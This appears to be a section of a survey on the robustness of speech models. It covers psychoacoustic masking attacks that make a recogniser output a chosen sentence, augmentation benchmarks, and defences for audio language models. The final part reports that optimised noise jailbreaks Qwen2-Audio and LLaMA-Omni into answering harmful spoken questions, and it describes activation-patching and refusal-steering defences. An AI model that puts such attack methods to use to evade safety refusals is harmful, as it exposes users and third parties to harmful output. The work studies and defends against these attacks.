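For images, perceptual adversarial training relies on LPIPS, a distance computed with a neural network. For sound, an older alternative from hearing research is to estimate auditory masking, the effect in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. The calculation is fairly simple.

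Qin and colleagues cut each recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and split each window into 1,025 narrow frequency bands. They then looked for maskers, which are local peaks that would be audible in silence and are the loudest sound among nearby frequencies. Each masker hides other sounds up to a level that falls with distance from the masker's frequency. They combined these levels with the quietest level a person can hear in silence to get a masking threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for every band $k$.

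The threshold acts as a separate noise budget for each band. Written as a perturbation set, it would be

$$S(x) = \{x+\delta : \bar p_\delta(k) \le \theta_x(k) \text{ in every window and band}\}$$

where $\bar p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the added noise $\delta$ in decibels, on a scale that puts the loudest band of the original window at 96. Qin and colleagues used a penalty instead of a hard limit, namely the average excess over the threshold:

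$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{1025}\sum_{k}\max\big(\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\big)$$

Suppose a loud vowel puts the threshold at 60 decibels near 1,000 Hz, while the threshold is 20 decibels at 5,000 Hz, where the speech has little energy. Noise at 50 decibels is inaudible near 1,000 Hz and isn't penalized, but at 5,000 Hz it is 30 decibels above the threshold. An L-infinity limit on the waveform can't separate these cases, because it restricts the size of each sample regardless of frequency.

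On 1,000 recordings, noise shaped this way made Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser, output a chosen wrong sentence every time. Listening tests also support the method. Listeners reported background noise in 23% of the altered recordings and 19% of the originals, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported it in 66% of recordings altered by Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack. The threshold doesn't hide the noise completely, though. When listeners compared two files directly, they called an altered recording and its original identical 76% of the time, against 85% for two copies of the same file.

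The masking set excludes every audible change, even harmless ones. A recording made in an ordinary bathroom is far outside the set because its echo continues into the pauses between words, where there is little to mask it. Even without an attack, simulated room acoustics raised Lingvo's word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number actually spoken) from 4.5% to 15.4%.

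The set also leaves out some changes that nobody can hear. No listener would notice a half-millisecond delay in a pure 1,000 Hz tone. But that delay is half a cycle, so subtracting the original from the delayed version leaves a tone with twice the amplitude, 6 decibels louder than the sound that was supposed to mask it. This is the audio version of the one-pixel shift. Masking can be used to predict whether someone will hear an added sound, but a delay isn't an added sound, even though subtraction represents it as one.

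No one seems to have trained a recogniser against all noise below the masking threshold, which would be the audio counterpart of perceptual adversarial training. Most of the parts exist. A developer could compute the threshold once before training, because it depends only on the original recording, and the penalty for exceeding it has a gradient. The search for such noise may be too slow, however. Qin and colleagues found the penalty hard to minimise directly, so they first found a small noise that fooled the recogniser and then reshaped it to fit under the threshold. Training would need a much faster method, just as Laidlaw and colleagues needed a fast version of their LPIPS attack. Even then, the model would have trained only on inaudible noise, and the developer would still have to choose rooms, speeds and accents some other way.

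### SpecAugment, recorded noise and simulated rooms

*SpecAugment* (2019), the best-known training perturbation for speech, alters the spectrogram, a picture of a recording with time along one axis and frequency along the other. It stretches the picture slightly in time, and it blanks out a band of neighbouring frequencies and an interval of time. These changes don't imitate any real acoustic condition. For a frequency mask, it draws a width $f$ uniformly between 0 and a maximum $F$, picks a random starting point $f_0$, and removes the channels from $f_0$ to $f_0+f$. Time masks work the same way.

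The stated aim was robustness to distortions in timing and to the loss of some frequencies or short segments. Masking only loosely fits the definition of a transformation, though, because a long enough time mask can remove a whole word. A listener would then have to guess the word from the rest of the sentence, and the model has to learn to do the same.

*MultiMed-ST* (2025), on translating medical speech, leaves out time warping because it takes the most computation of SpecAugment's three operations and has the least effect. *A Policy-based Approach to the SpecAugment Method for Low Resource E2E ASR* (2022) uses a policy to choose among the three during training. Calibrated Adversarial Sampling applies the same idea to images, but it chooses among attacks instead of random augmentations.

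The alternative is to imitate real conditions. *SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compares masking with a simulator that draws a random room size, echo time, microphone position and noise level for each training recording. The noise came from YouTube audio and a collection of real-life sounds. The table shows word error rates, so lower is better. The "noisy search" recordings are the spoken search queries after the same simulator has processed them.

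| Training recordings | Search | Noisy search | Audiobook | Telephone | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.7% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| Simulated rooms and noise | 6.6% | 9.6% | 4.6% | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| Masking | 6.2% | 12.9% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Both on every recording | 6.9% | 9.7% | 4.5% | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| 80% masked, 20% simulated | 6.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

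Masking beat the simulator on all four sets without simulated noise, including telephone speech, which it does nothing to imitate. On noisy search, it closed only 30% of the gap between ordinary training and the simulator. Robustness to missing pieces therefore carries over to noise, but not very far. (The noisy set does favour the simulator, which produced both the training and the test noise.)

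The last row is the most useful for someone choosing a training set. With simulated rooms and noise in just a fifth of the recordings, the model did slightly better on noisy search than one trained only on simulated recordings, and it kept nearly all the benefits of masking. Mintun and colleagues similarly found that a small share of noisy training images kept errors on noisy images low. Applying both perturbations to the same recording worked less well and was worse than the simulator alone on three of the five sets, perhaps because masking removed information the model needed to recognize speech in noise.

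None of this involved an adversary. The simulator draws its rooms at random, and so do the test sets.

### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested recognisers on a much wider range of sounds. It applied 114 perturbations to clean recordings of audiobooks and talks. The perturbations include real background noise at signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 decibels, real and simulated rooms, changes of speed and pitch, filters, and musical effects such as tremolo. It also used real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties, which software simulates poorly, and added voices from speech generators.

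The benchmark also has two attacks that search for noise. One uses projected gradient descent to find the worst noise for each recording, and the other looks for a single pattern that works on many recordings.

The basic score is the rise in word error rate compared with clean speech. For everything except the attacks, Shah and colleagues divide this rise by an estimate of how much the perturbation degraded the sound, so that errors on mildly altered speech count for more. Only the last column, which shows the undivided rise, is in percentage points.

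| Model | Error on clean speech | Accents | Background noise | Rooms and echo | Average, ordinary changes | Noise optimised per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 11.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 13.0 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 5.9% | 11.6 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 15.0 | 69.1 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 13.9 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 38.9 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 60.6 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 42.4 | 31.1 |

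Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, withstood ordinary changes best of the models compared, although its developers used no augmentation except SpecAugment. Shah and colleagues suspect that Whisper's training data already included film soundtracks, music and speech from many kinds of room. If so, these perturbations were not new to Whisper, and its robustness came from varied data rather than from SpecAugment's masking. The researchers did not measure the variety of the training data separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Across the models, larger ones tended to be more robust, while the number of hours of training data made little difference.

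The order reverses in the last column. Of the nine English models in the main comparison, Wav2Vec 2.0 large was the worst on ordinary changes and the best against noise optimised for each recording. Across all nine, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.3, so a developer can infer almost nothing about one from the other. The distinction between random variation and an adversary that searches for harmful changes therefore matters for sound too.

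The ranking of the nine models changes even between the two attacks. A small version of Whisper had the best score against the shared noise pattern, with a rise of 2.7 points, and the worst against noise fitted to each recording, with a rise of 88.5 points.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well score better. A high average can also hide a severe failure. Canary did well on most ordinary changes to Spanish speech, but accents raised its word error rate by 205 percentage points. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.)

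### Adversarial training on bird sounds

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) warns that adversarial training can leave a recogniser vulnerable to attack methods and threat models it didn't train on. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues ran a more detailed test. They trained models to identify species from clear recordings of individual birds, then tested them on field recordings with wind, other animals and several birds calling at once.

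Their training attack added L-infinity noise to the spectrogram in a single gradient step. Because the spectrogram is logarithmic, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the energy at each point by a fixed factor. The noise can therefore be louder where the recording is louder, which roughly resembles masking.

They tested two networks, ConvNeXt and AudioProtoPNet, the second of which compares sounds with learned examples. The table gives precision averaged over species and over seven field datasets. Its last three columns give a robustness score under a ten-step attack, with one column for each of three noise limits. A score of 1 means the attack did no damage.

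| Network and training | Precision on field recordings | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet, adversarial | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered recordings. It usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but those images tend to resemble the training data, and these recordings didn't. The gain was largest on a noisy dataset with many overlapping calls, where AudioProtoPNet's precision rose from 0.25 to 0.32. Kireev and colleagues had found a similar benefit on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

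The training nearly failed as a defence. The models were trained with a noise limit of 0.1, but an attack with a limit of 0.05 reduced all their scores to almost zero. The single-step attack used in training probably caused this, since Mądry and colleagues saw the same thing on images at larger perturbation sizes. AudioProtoPNet held up much better, scoring 0.56 at the same 0.05 limit, against an attack that distorts the network's internal features without aiming directly at a wrong answer. A developer who ran only that test would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

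It's also unclear how much of the gain on field recordings came from the altered spectrograms, because the procedure perturbs the network's weights too, and the ordinary models had neither treatment. Heinrich and colleagues leave echo, microphone differences and changing background noise for future work, so this isn't yet evidence that spectrogram noise covers any particular acoustic transformation.

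### Defences for audio language models

An audio language model responds to spoken requests, and its developers want it to refuse harmful ones however they sound. The defences below change the model's internal activations while it runs, rather than training it on perturbations.

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) first measured the problem on two open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni, using 246 harmful questions in synthetic speech. Neither model complied with any question in clean speech or with uniform random noise added, so both would have scored perfectly on a safety test based on random noise. With optimised noise, Qwen2-Audio complied 79% of the time and LLaMA-Omni 92%.

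Their main defence, activation patching, finds the neurons whose activity changes most between a clean recording and its attacked version, then overwrites their values with values from clean audio. The best versions stopped up to 99% of the attacks on Qwen2-Audio. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language part of the model left its usefulness score unchanged at 6.8 out of 10 and raised its word error rate on clean speech from 2.6% to 3.2%. An earlier defence, masking the attack with white noise, raised the error rate to 27.9% at the highest noise level tested.

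The 99% figure is optimistic because Djanibekov and colleagues used the true clean recording for the patch. A deployed model would have only the attacked audio and would need a denoiser to estimate the clean version, as in their usefulness tests. They also built the attacks against the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the defence could optimise noise to survive both the denoiser and the patch, so a security test needs to include such attacks.

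Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, which appeared at ICML 2026, push the model towards refusal instead of trying to repair its hearing. They compare average activations on harmful spoken requests with and without the written sentence "I cannot assist with that", and call the difference $\hat v$. Adding $\hat v$ to every activation would also make the model refuse innocent requests. They therefore remove the part of $\hat v$ that lies along the main directions $U$ in which activations vary on safe requests:

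$$h' = h + \alpha\,(I - UU^\top)\,\hat v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On Qwen2-Audio, this reduced the share of harmful answers on one test set from 51.6% to 10.8%, while the model's score for general usefulness barely changed.

Lin and colleagues then added noise to the waveform.

| Spoken requests to Qwen2-Audio | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, SARSteer |
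|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.6% | 10.8% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 27.2% | 7.2% |
| Gradient-based noise | 24.4% | 6.0% |

The defence helps in every row, but the undefended model gave fewer harmful answers under attack than on clean speech. Lin and colleagues think the noise made the requests harder to understand. An attack that makes the target safer can't show how a defence would fare against a competent attacker. The optimised noise in the SPIRIT experiments made the same model give more harmful answers, so a stronger test is possible.

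They also tried changes of accent, emphasis and emotion. Harmful answers fell from three in 200 to one in 200, but these counts are too small to show whether the defence works under those changes.

### Image results that the audio studies leave untested

Much of what a developer might borrow from image research is still an assumption for sound. The studies above don't report union accuracy over different kinds of acoustic change, so they don't show how often a recogniser transcribes the same sentence correctly under all three of noise, echo and a change of pitch. They also don't measure how training on a single kind of change affects robustness to the others. It is an open question whether training on noise makes a recogniser worse at fast speech, in the way that training an image model on one perturbation can reduce its robustness to another.

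Speech Robust Bench searches for the worst added noise, but it applies speed, pitch and echo at preset strengths. On image rotations, gradient search did badly and a grid search exposed far more errors. Pitch and speed, like rotation, have one parameter each, so a similar test would take little compute. Trying 31 settings of each would produce 961 versions of a recording, not many more than the 775 in the image grid.

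Combining noise with another transformation may affect audio differently from images. Rotating an image made noise attacks stronger because the attacker controlled both the rotation and the noise. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, noise designed for direct input to the recogniser never produced the chosen sentence after passing through a simulated room. Noise optimised over many random rooms succeeded 63% of the time, but every listener could hear it. A room that the attacker doesn't control therefore gives some protection against inaudible noise, though these rooms were all simulated, and a recogniser that accepts uploaded files lacks this protection.
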